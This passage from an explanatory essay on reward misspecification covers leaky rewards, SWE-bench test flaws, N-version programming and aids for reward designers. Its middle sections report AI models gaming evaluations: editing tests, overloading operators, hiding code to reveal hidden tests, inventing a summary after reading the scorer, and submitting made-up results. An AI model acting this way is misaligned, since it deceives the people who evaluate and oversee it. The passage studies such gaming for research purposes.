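OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but in July 2026 it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its public tasks were broken too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers working separately, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). The engineers chose overly loose tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found this fault in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, had independently audited the whole set and estimated that 15–24%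 of the tasks were impossible to solve, in some cases because the tests demanded exact class names.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Finding loose tests requires checking solutions that passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that code changes can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. Of the changes the study classed as certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they also altered the program's behaviour in some additional, faulty way. The benchmark includes tests meant to confirm that unrelated features still work, but no set of tests covers everything that should stay the same.

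*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, which generates plausible but wrong solutions that pass the existing tests and then writes new tests to catch them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had previously passed, about a fifth. That figure depends on the new tests being accurate, and they may have rejected some correct solutions.

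SWE-ABS made some tests too strict while trying to make them less loose. It strengthened the tests with the developers' own solution to each problem in view. Before its main evaluation, it inspected all 500 problems and found 53 with new tests tied to details of that solution. It revised or removed those tests.

### One solution in mind

Programmers may write tests that are too strict or too loose because they have their own solution in mind. Suppose a programmer has to remove repeated names from a mailing list. Her program sorts the names alphabetically and deletes any name that matches the one before it. Her test checks that the result is in alphabetical order and has no repeats. The test rejects a program that keeps the names in their original order, although nobody asked for sorting. It also accepts a program that deletes every name, because an empty list has no repeats. She didn't think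 to check that the names were still there, because her own program couldn't lose any.

The driving rewards have similar faults. A designer who pictures a careful driver staying in the middle of the lane may reward that directly, which penalises moving over to give a cyclist more room. The imagined driver is also smooth and considerate, so the designer may see no need for a term for passengers' comfort. This is a guess about what designers were thinking, but it would explain why the rewards specify some behaviours too narrowly and omit others.

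OpenAI similarly explains that tests are strict because developers write them to check the particular change they accompany, not to define a standard that any correct solution could meet. The 53 problems in SWE-ABS also suggest that seeing one solution affects what people or programs test for.

But the explanation doesn't cover every strict test. In the case with three bugs, the developers' tests suited their own change. The mismatch arose later, when the people who assembled the benchmark paired those tests with a description of only one bug. The developers also weren't writing graders for AI models. Their colleagues had read the discussion and could ask why a test had failed. Part of what looks like an oversight by the test's author comes from using the test for a new purpose.

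Strict tests can also create a leak, because a model can pass them by remembering the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

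### Programs that fail together

Published rewards and tests are poor evidence of whether people make the same omissions independently, because designers read one another's work. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, kept people apart while they worked on the same problem. Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by running several separately written versions of a program and taking the majority answer. The usual calculations of how well this works assume that the versions fail independently. On that assumption, if each program fails on one input in a thousand, a given pair should fail together on one in a million.

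In an experiment Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 trial inputs, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more. The programs were individually reliable, failing on 0.07% of inputs on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

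The programs could fail together without containing the same mistake. In a later article, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers explain that many of the faults looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs, but the same inputs exposed them. Communication between classmates can't explain this, since the shared failures all involved programs from both universities. In one case, the faults of a participant with more than ten years of professional experience coincided with those of a student who had none.

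Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. The critics complained that the programmers were students following a casual process, that the program was small, and that the testing was inadequate. They also thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. A NASA-led group also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently, using 20 programs from four universities and a process close to the one the critics recommended. Knight and Leveson concede that all these experiments used students, and they claim their result only for the one program they studied. They chose which criticisms to quote, so their reply may understate the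 critics' case.

One of their answers is especially relevant to people who check their own reward functions. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and reported in 1988 that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused programs to fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write test data are liable to make the same errors as the programmers.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers, producing 48 programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) also mentions the shared specification as a possible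 cause in the human experiments. The failures overlapped only partly, so taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed.

These programmers were implementing a specification that someone else had written, whereas a reward designer writes the specification. A missile program can miscalculate an angle without leaving out anything its author wanted. The closest evidence about rewards comes from Booth's 30 experts, whose leaky functions mostly failed only when food and water were far apart. Their mistakes coincided where the task was hardest, as the missile programs' failures did, but they were mistakes in the numbers. Nobody seems to have asked several designers to write rewards for the same task independently and from scratch, and then compared which terms were missing.

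### What the finished formula hides

Some designers leave terms out of a reward on purpose, so a missing term, such as one for fuel, doesn't show that the designer forgot it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to include only the necessary attributes, because extra terms make a reward harder to tune and can obscure its main purpose.

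Lack of time is a less convincing reason for leaving out comfort, since a basic penalty for harsh acceleration takes one line of code. Convenience could still explain it, because that line adds another weight to tune. Even an included term can be hard to interpret. The CARLA reward's weight of 0.00002 for collision damage could be a mistake, a number chosen for a different unit, or a deliberate decision to let the agent crash while it learned. Knox and colleagues corresponded with many of the designers and report how the teams tuned their rewards, but not why any attribute was missing.

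Auditors compare a reward function with a list of what it should contain, and the list may be incomplete. Abouelazm and colleagues judged comfort by the most complete definition they could find, and noticed that it ignored how quickly the steering angle changes. If the auditor and the designer both overlook something, the audit won't find it. Auditors also see only the published version of a reward function. Knox and colleagues think they saw no blatant loopholes because the designers had probably found and removed them before publication, which would leave mainly the faults that are hard to notice by watching the car.

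Early drafts could reveal more than finished papers about why a reward term is missing. If an old version of the code includes a comfort term that was removed before publication, someone considered comfort and decided against it. If the term never appears, the designer may have forgotten about comfort or rejected it without recording the decision.

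## How much of the fault lies with the designer and how much with the optimiser

Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues compared give a car that crashes a higher return than a parked one, yet in their audit they found no trained agent blatantly exploiting a loophole. A reward function can be badly wrong without producing obviously bad behaviour. An agent's behaviour also depends on the optimiser, the search or learning process used to find high-scoring behaviour, and researchers divide the blame between the designer and the optimiser in different ways.

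### Three positions

Krakovna and colleagues attribute gaming to "misspecification of the intended task, rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". An algorithm is meant to find behaviour that scores highly, and one that flips a block over to raise its bottom face has succeeded. They compare such tricks with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and was pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol. They think the same inventiveness produces both, and that people welcome the result only if the specification was right.

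A second view is that a strong enough search will find a gap in almost any specification, so a designer who leaves one has made no unusual mistake. The theorem on omitted attributes supports this for an idealised agent that optimises to the limit. Pan and colleagues come close to this view when they predict that, without countermeasures, reward hacking will become more pronounced as researchers train agents with more resources. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, call gaming "a fundamental challenge arising from RL reasoning training", which attributes much of the cause to how developers train the models.

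The third position is that gaming needs both a gap in the reward function and an optimiser able to find it. Krakovna and colleagues also hold this view. They point out that a poor algorithm may miss an intricate solution that a very good one finds, and so stay closer to what the designer wanted. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold for language models. In its test environment, visible hacking appeared only once a model showed a measurable understanding of the scorer and how to exploit it.

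If a failure requires both the designer's mistake and the optimiser's search, nobody can divide the fault between them into percentages. Suppose the library robot wastes its day pulling out books and putting them back, only because the reward function gives credit for reshelving any book and the robot happened to try pulling one out. Correcting the reward would remove the whole problem, and so would a search too weak to discover the trick, so either cause could be given all the blame.

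Something similar happened in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave language models computer tasks with tempting shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts at a rate of 13.9%, while the related model DeepSeek-V3 did so at a rate of 0.6%, which is 96% lower. In a separate comparison, Thaman kept the models the same and closed the shortcuts, for example by removing a folder that contained the answers. The models completed as many tasks as before, but exploits fell by 88%, which adds up to far more than 100% when combined with the 96% difference between the two DeepSeek models.

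The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but their later training differs in several ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. The counts are also small. If each step of a chained task counts as an attempt, the rates would fit 25 exploits by one model and 1 by the other, in 180 attempts each.

### The same reward with a stronger search

A more useful experiment changes one cause while keeping the other fixed. In 2022, Pan and colleagues kept each of their nine faulty rewards unchanged and made the agent stronger, mainly by making its neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

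In one task, the agent drives a car that has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true objective is mainly to keep journeys short, but the reward is the average speed of the traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. The table uses invented speeds for 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road, and counts the stopped car's journey as 600 seconds because the run ends then.

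| The car on the slip road | Its speed | Speed of the other 20 | Average speed | Average time to travel 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 20 m/s | 25 m/s | 24.8 m/s | 40 s |
| Stays put | 0 m/s | 30 m/s | 28.6 m/s | 60 s |

Staying put raises the reward by 15% and makes the average journey 50% longer, because one stranded car hardly affects the average speed but adds a lot to the average journey time.

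As the agents grew stronger, true performance fell for five of the nine rewards. For four of these five, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Stopping a car takes no skill, so the smaller networks could presumably do it but had not learned that it raised the reward. A designer who tested only small networks would have seen cars merging as intended and might have approved the reward.

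In the motorway task, Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the faulty reward and the true one, so comparing the two might have given some warning. But in most cases the two were positively correlated, even where training on the faulty reward lowered the true one.

The four harmless cases count against the simplest version of the second position. In an Atari game about flying a plane up a river, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game's normal score as the true objective. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, although the reward did not include the points. Here a stronger search improved true performance because the wrong reward and the right one favoured much the same flying. (Some agents did exploit a bug that kept the plane motionless at the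 start of the level.)

Whether a result counts as a fault can also depend on whose objective is used to judge it. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues called this a failure because they had defined the true objective as the patient's expected costs, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. A patient whose insurer paid for the insulin might well prefer the larger network.

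Researchers have since run similar comparisons on language models, and the results depend on how they define a stronger search. More reinforcement learning seems to increase gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want, such as recording an invalid sale to meet a quota. They tested four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on maths, coding and sometimes other tasks. The second model gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the rise may reflect greater ability, because the first models often could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat.

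Giving a trained model more time to reason had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models this way, and all six gamed more overall with high reasoning effort than with low. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed less in at least one setting.

General capability shows no such pattern. In hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model sometimes tried to cheat, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems, found no significant trend in hacking over time, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data with the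 better of two rewards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no conclusion about the general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed many more of the hidden ones than stronger models did. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates.

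That measure can't distinguish cheating from an honest failure to build features that work together. At least one agent did cheat, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But some of the improvement in stronger models is probably just better programming. More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as the agents kept revising their programs.

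A capable agent may be better both at finding exploits and at doing the task honestly, which would help explain these results. In the motorway task, the trick earned more reward than honest driving, so greater ability pushed the agent towards it. When honest work can earn full marks, a capable model has less to gain from cheating. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since models that almost never exploited the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often.

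### The same reward without learning

Researchers can also keep a reward and remove the learning algorithm, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did with the humanoid robots that flailed. The human-written reward for walking multiplies scores for standing upright, moving at close to one metre per second and using little effort. The reward for crawling replaces the score for standing upright with scores for keeping low and staying inside a tunnel.

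Two raters watched clips of 67 learned policies on these tasks. Nine exceeded 75% of the human-written reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers had trained these nine on rewards that a language model wrote without seeing the human-written one. Most of the methods used the human-written reward indirectly, to choose among the resulting policies and guide revisions. Each search trained 40 policies, so even this indirect use was enough to find strange behaviour that scored well.

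The researchers use their two hand-scripted policies to argue that the strange gaits were not a quirk of reinforcement learning. These policies earned comparable reward by hopping backwards and rocking in place. No learning algorithm produced them, so the reward function must assign high reward to behaviour that nobody would call walking or crawling.

This supports Krakovna and colleagues' position, though people wrote the scripts after seeing what the trained agents did and may not have thought of hopping backwards otherwise. Still, the scripts show that the strange behaviour was simple enough for a person to write down, so a designer could have checked for it without training an agent.

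This evidence does not prove a leak in the strict sense, because the reward for a human-like walk is unknown and cannot be measured from any of the nine high-scoring policies. If a human-like walk earned far more than hopping backwards, the reward function would rank the two correctly, and the searches would have failed by stopping at a mediocre solution. Scripting a normal walk and measuring its reward would settle the matter, but a walk is much harder to script than a hop.

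The ratings also have weaknesses. Both raters were co-authors who knew the study's purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. On the humanoid tasks they gave the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, so other people would probably agree with most of those scores. But they were scoring how closely the behaviour matched what they expected, and an unexpected solution can be a good one, like AlphaGo's Move 37. Someone who only needs a robot to cross a warehouse might not mind if it hops backwards, but couldn't use one that rocks in place.

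### Rewards written by language models

If leaks come from the limits of human imagination, reward functions written by language models might leak in different places. Language models have written reward code since Eureka and similar systems appeared, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmarks.

Later systems account for much that a simple measure of success leaves out. DrEureka, which prepares policies for real robots, adds a request for stable, smooth motion to the prompt. REvolve has people compare videos of tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to put into numbers. RDA was a response to policies that, trained with feedback such as a success rate, reached the goal but ignored the rest of the instruction. In RDA, a model that can interpret images divides the instruction into smaller tasks and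 judges each one. Someone had to notice that success alone was not enough, just as when people write reward functions themselves.

The newest results suggest the problem remains. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward in the comparison of methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, including the one behind the simulated itch-scratcher that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons. None of the methods consistently produced successful, natural behaviour on the humanoid or patient-care tasks.

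The model's reward may have included a term for force with too little weight, so the violent policy doesn't show that the reward omitted force. The simulator's human-written reward contains terms for contact force, and the violent policy still scored well on it. Both the human-written and machine-written rewards therefore allowed the same behaviour.

The researchers also measured the distance between the two kinds of reward, which is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, the machine-written rewards averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 from the human-written ones, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Five rounds of revision did not bring them closer. However, they calculated the distance over states that a competent policy visits, so two rewards that are close by this measure could still give completely different scores when a robot arm crushes someone. They could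 also share the same leak.

If language models leave the same gaps in reward functions as people, they may have learned to do so from human text. Published reward functions often omit comfort, and a model trained on hundreds of them may have learned to omit it too. The researchers acknowledge that some information about the tasks may have leaked into the models they used, because the benchmarks are public.

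An incomplete task description is a simpler explanation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* points out that descriptions usually specify what to achieve but leave out much of how to achieve it. A human designer given only the words "scratch the patient's itch" might also write a reward with no limit on force. To separate the explanations, researchers could give a model the same task with and without the sentence "the patient must not feel pain". If the model wrote an adequate force limit only when it saw the sentence, the description would be mainly to blame. If it often failed even with the sentence, something in its training or its skill at setting weights would be the more likely cause. Asking the model to list everything that could go wrong before it writes any code would show whether it already knew about the constraint.

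A third possible cause is selection. Suppose a model includes a force limit in nine out of ten of the rewards it writes, and that gentler policies always score slightly lower because they sometimes lose contact with the skin. Eureka keeps the best-scoring of eight rewards, so it would keep one with a force limit only if all eight had one. The chance of that is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, which means the limit would be lost in more than half of such rounds even though the model rarely omits it. The same would happen to a person who wrote eight versions and kept the one with the best score.

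The study used one main model to write rewards and covered only simulated robots, so it can't show how common these gaps are among machine-written rewards in general. The researchers hypothesise that the difference between scores and natural behaviour will widen as methods improve, unless natural behaviour becomes part of the objective.

### Agents that know what the designer wanted

Unlike the simulated robots, language models often have a representation of what their designers want, so researchers can state the intention outright and see whether the gaming stops.

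*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for existing coding problems so that the tests contradict the written description. A model can pass only by violating the description, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. Models cheated in ways that ranged from editing the tests to overloading operators, which means changing what a symbol such as "==" does.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit particular features of their environment, which substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. In one setting, a model has to answer questions stored in separate files, one of which is empty. The prompt mentions that a program will check only that every question has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that an article it was supposed to summarise was missing, read the scoring program and invented a summary.

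METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a whole evaluation unreliable. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

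METR was trying to estimate how long a task the model can complete in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Counting cheats as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR doesn't consider either figure reliable. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so whoever wrote the instructions may be responsible for part of the model's cheating rate.

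A high rate of cheating doesn't establish that a model knew it was doing something unwanted. AISI found more direct evidence in cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took the action. But models often wrote nothing about this. When AISI asked them afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time. They often said the actions were allowed, and AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding.

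Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of exploits, but giving a rationale is not the same as admitting to cheating. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was supposed to train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It submitted an empty file and made-up results, and explained that it was "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". People give similar excuses, and it is hard to tell from the words alone whether the writer believes them.

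A model may also know how to exploit a scorer without ever doing so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* compared three families of models before and after training to follow instructions. The trained versions scored higher on its index of how well a model understands the scorer and its weaknesses. Llama 3, for example, rose from 0.65 to 0.82. Yet safety training could partly suppress the hacking itself.

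At least some models, then, exploit a scorer after considering that they shouldn't. Tacit assumptions can't fully explain these cases, because someone had written the condition down or the model had worked it out, but the score still didn't depend on it. Suppose the owner of the vase tells the box-moving robot to be careful with it, and the robot understands. If the robot still maximises a reward of 50 for moving the box and nothing for keeping the vase intact, the warning has no effect on its choice.

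A defender of the tacit-assumption account could reply that the omission happened earlier, in training. Nothing rewarded these models during most of the tests, so their tendency to pursue the score presumably came from their training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code to suit particular tests partly because training had rewarded this. The people who built that training may have assumed that any program that passed the tests solved the problem, and not thought to require anything more.

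That is plausible, and it would mean the problem began with a designer's omission after all. But the omission would have been made by whoever designed the training, often long before anyone wrote the task in which the model cheats. A user can't repair it by stating every condition they care about, because the model may still hand in work that breaks one.

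## What helps designers find what they left out

Researchers have built several aids for people who write reward functions, and each aid targets a supposed cause of leaks. If an aid works, that is evidence for the cause it targets, though the evidence is weaker if the aid could have worked for some other reason. Most aids only correct the weights on variables the designer has already thought of, but a few can reveal a missing variable.

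### Reading a reward as a listener would

A removal man doesn't need to be told to avoid breaking a vase. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, tries to give robots some of this ability to infer what was left unsaid. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind when writing it. The researchers compare this to how a listener interprets a speaker, and cite Grice.

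In one example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it. But Alice had only places without lava in mind. A lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour there, so its absence from her reward is not evidence that lava is harmless.

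The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ stands for the weights Alice wrote and M̃ for her training environment, the probability that her true weights are w is

$$
P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi\bigr)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)
$$

φ̃ counts the cells of each terrain that the robot crosses in training under Alice's reward, so wᵀφ̃ is what that route would be worth if w were true. β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, and P(w) is how likely w seemed beforehand.

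Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true reward is −1 for each dirt cell and either −3 or −1 for each grass cell. In training, the robot can reach the target over 8 cells of dirt or 5 cells of grass, and the reward function Alice wrote sends it over the dirt. For simplicity, suppose also that she could have written only one other reward function, which would have sent it over the grass, and that β is 1. If the true reward for grass is −3 per cell, the dirt route is worth −8 and the grass route −15, and the chance that Alice would write the reward function she did is 99.9%. If it is −1, the routes are worth −8 and −5, and the chance falls to about 5%. A robot that started with both grass values equally likely should now assign a probability of about 95% to −3.

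The same calculation for lava leaves the robot as unsure about lava's value as it was at the start, because neither training route crosses lava and so every possible value gives the same result. Suppose the robot considers three values equally likely and then has to choose between two routes.

| True value of a lava cell | Short route: 4 dirt, 2 lava | Way round: 10 dirt |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −44 | −10 |
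| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +20 | 36 | −10 |

The short route averages −4, so a robot that maximised the average would still drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare worst cases instead. The short route's worst case is −44 and the detour's is −10, so the robot takes the detour. The disadvantage, shown in the bottom row, is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar terrain that might be valuable. The researchers acknowledge that a robot this cautious would avoid a giant pot of gold.

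They tested the method on simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. In the easier version, the robot had a sensor that identified lava. In the harder version, it received only 50 raw numbers for each cell. It still avoided lava when the reward was a direct function of those numbers, but did worse when the reward relied on a program that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched the behaviour Alice's reward produced, and work out how unsure to be about it. The sorting made it much harder to find a matching sum.

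Inverse reward design can protect something the designer left out, as long as the robot's sensors register a difference. But the robot only avoids the thing, so the designer doesn't learn what she left out. Side-effect penalties, such as the one in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, are also meant to protect things she didn't mention, but they don't involve inferring what she had in mind.

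The experiment is a limited test of the diagnosis because no person wrote any of the rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, likewise assumes that the designer knows the true reward "implicitly". The Hungry Thirsty experiment provides some human evidence for the central assumption, since most of the leaky rewards worked when the food was near the water and failed when it was far away. But the assumption can also lead to errors. Suppose a robot breaks a vase during training while the designer is watching the box, and she approves the reward. The method would count her approval as evidence that she doesn't mind broken vases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled only simple random errors by the designer and planned to study systematic ones later.

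### Showing designers where the reward may fail

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a program that does this by choosing which environment the designer should look at next.

1. The designer writes a reward that works in a first environment.
2. The program uses inverse reward design to estimate which weights she might really want, and represents its estimate with 500 possible sets of weights.
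3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random and calculates how much it could learn from her reward for each one.
4. It shows her the most informative environment. She watches what the robot does there and revises the reward, and the program returns to the second step.

The program scores a candidate environment M by how much it would reduce the entropy H, a measure of uncertainty about the true weights w:

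$$
f(M)=\mathbb{H}\bigl[w\mid\text{rewards so far}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathbb{H}\bigl[w\mid\text{rewards so far and her reward for }M\bigr]\Bigr]
$$

An environment scores highly if different plausible weights would lead to different behaviour there. On an open road, a car might drive the same way under all of them. In front of a narrow gap, some weights would make it overtake and others would make it brake, so the designer's answer rules many of them out. Her current reward is only one of the plausible candidates, so it has a fair chance of being wrong in a high-scoring environment. The program therefore tends to find failures without searching for them directly.

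He and Dragan tried it on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane of a road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features: speed, control effort, position in the lane, and distance from cars, obstacles and the edges of the road. Over Zoom, fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' institution spent ten minutes getting used to the features, then designed rewards over four rounds. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the next environment: the information score, a difficulty score that was higher when cars and cones were closer, and random choice.

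Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation instead:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly
- accelerating or steering hard enough to be uncomfortable
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging.

Rewards designed with the information score led to the fewest violations on average in new environments. The experts' ratings also indicated that this score found more revealing failures than the difficulty score. In some of these failures, the car narrowly avoided a collision and broke none of the seven rules. The difficulty score kept producing crowded scenes, whose problems the experts had probably already fixed. The information score could pick scenes that looked easy, and in one example the car crashed on a fairly empty road.

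This fits the idea that designers miss failures because they picture the wrong situations. But the researchers wrote the formula for the difficulty score, and no group of experts chose their own environments, so the study didn't compare the program with what designers would imagine on their own. It also tested only weights, since each of the seven violations corresponds to one of the six features, and the experts therefore already had a term for everything the researchers counted.

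The program can't discover a missing variable by itself. If none of the rewards it considers includes pedestrians, it won't rate any environment as informative about them, and this simulator contained no pedestrians. But the designer may notice something new while she watches the car. In He and Dragan's method, she can then add a feature, and the program recalculates its estimates from all her earlier rewards with that feature included. So the method can help reveal a missing variable, but only if the simulator can produce the problem and the designer recognises it.

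### One environment at a time

A designer usually needs one set of weights that works everywhere, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in the next. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward for each environment. Their program treats each reward as separate evidence about the true weights θ and combines them:

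$$
P(\theta\mid\tilde\theta_1,\dots,\tilde\theta_N)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\tilde\theta_i\mid\theta,\tilde M_i)
$$

Each factor is the chance that the designer would have written θ̃ᵢ for environment M̃ᵢ if θ were what she wanted. For example, the reward function she writes for a room with a vase and a table but no people shows how she trades off the vase against the table. The one she writes for a room with a person and a table shows how she trades off the person against the table. From the two together, the program can estimate fairly well how much she cares about the vase compared with the person.

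Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing one reward for all of them. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Thirty people set weights for routes across five grid maps, and 60 did so for a robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average, and the robot's shortfall in true reward in new environments was 70% smaller. Part of this improvement could have come from the program's inference rather than from dividing up the work, so the researchers applied the same inference to the single rewards. Separate rewards still did better.

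In further experiments with five types of terrain, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four types. They made little difference when each map had two, because weighing two types against each other is easy, or when each had all five, because each map was then as complicated as the whole problem. This is consistent with the idea that people misjudge weights partly because they have to consider too many trade-offs at once. The pattern was clear in people's ratings of how easy the task was, but for time and errors it was not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

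The vase had its own slider, so participants couldn't forget it, and they could see the route the robot was supposed to take. Dividing up the work therefore improved only the weights. A designer who considers one room at a time might notice more of what is in it, but participants had no way to add a feature for anything they noticed.

### Checking a reward against someone's preferences

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of behaviours, and a program checks whether the reward puts each pair in the same order. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

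$$
\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}
$$

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. As with τ, a score of 1 means complete agreement.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* gives an example with a self-driving car.

| What the car does | Expected return | Order by reward | Order by a person |
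|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrives nine times in ten, otherwise crashes | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the designer lowers the return for a crash from −50 to −100, the risky trips average −1, parking comes second and the score rises to 1. But a perfect score covers only the comparisons that somebody made. Under the new reward, a car that crashes once in a hundred trips still earns 8.9 on average, much more than a parked car. The score also weights each pair equally, so 0.67 could reflect a dangerous mistake or a trivial one.

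The 2025 study gave 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 runs in the Hungry Thirsty world and asked them to choose between pairs of finished reward functions. When they saw only the rewards, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, though three of the 11 chose correctly every time. Showing them the coefficient as well raised the overall figure to 93%, and adding a chart of the rankings raised it to 95%. Their average workload rating fell from 3.2 to about 1.9 on a seven-point scale. They also seemed to decide faster, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the times did not include producing the ranking.

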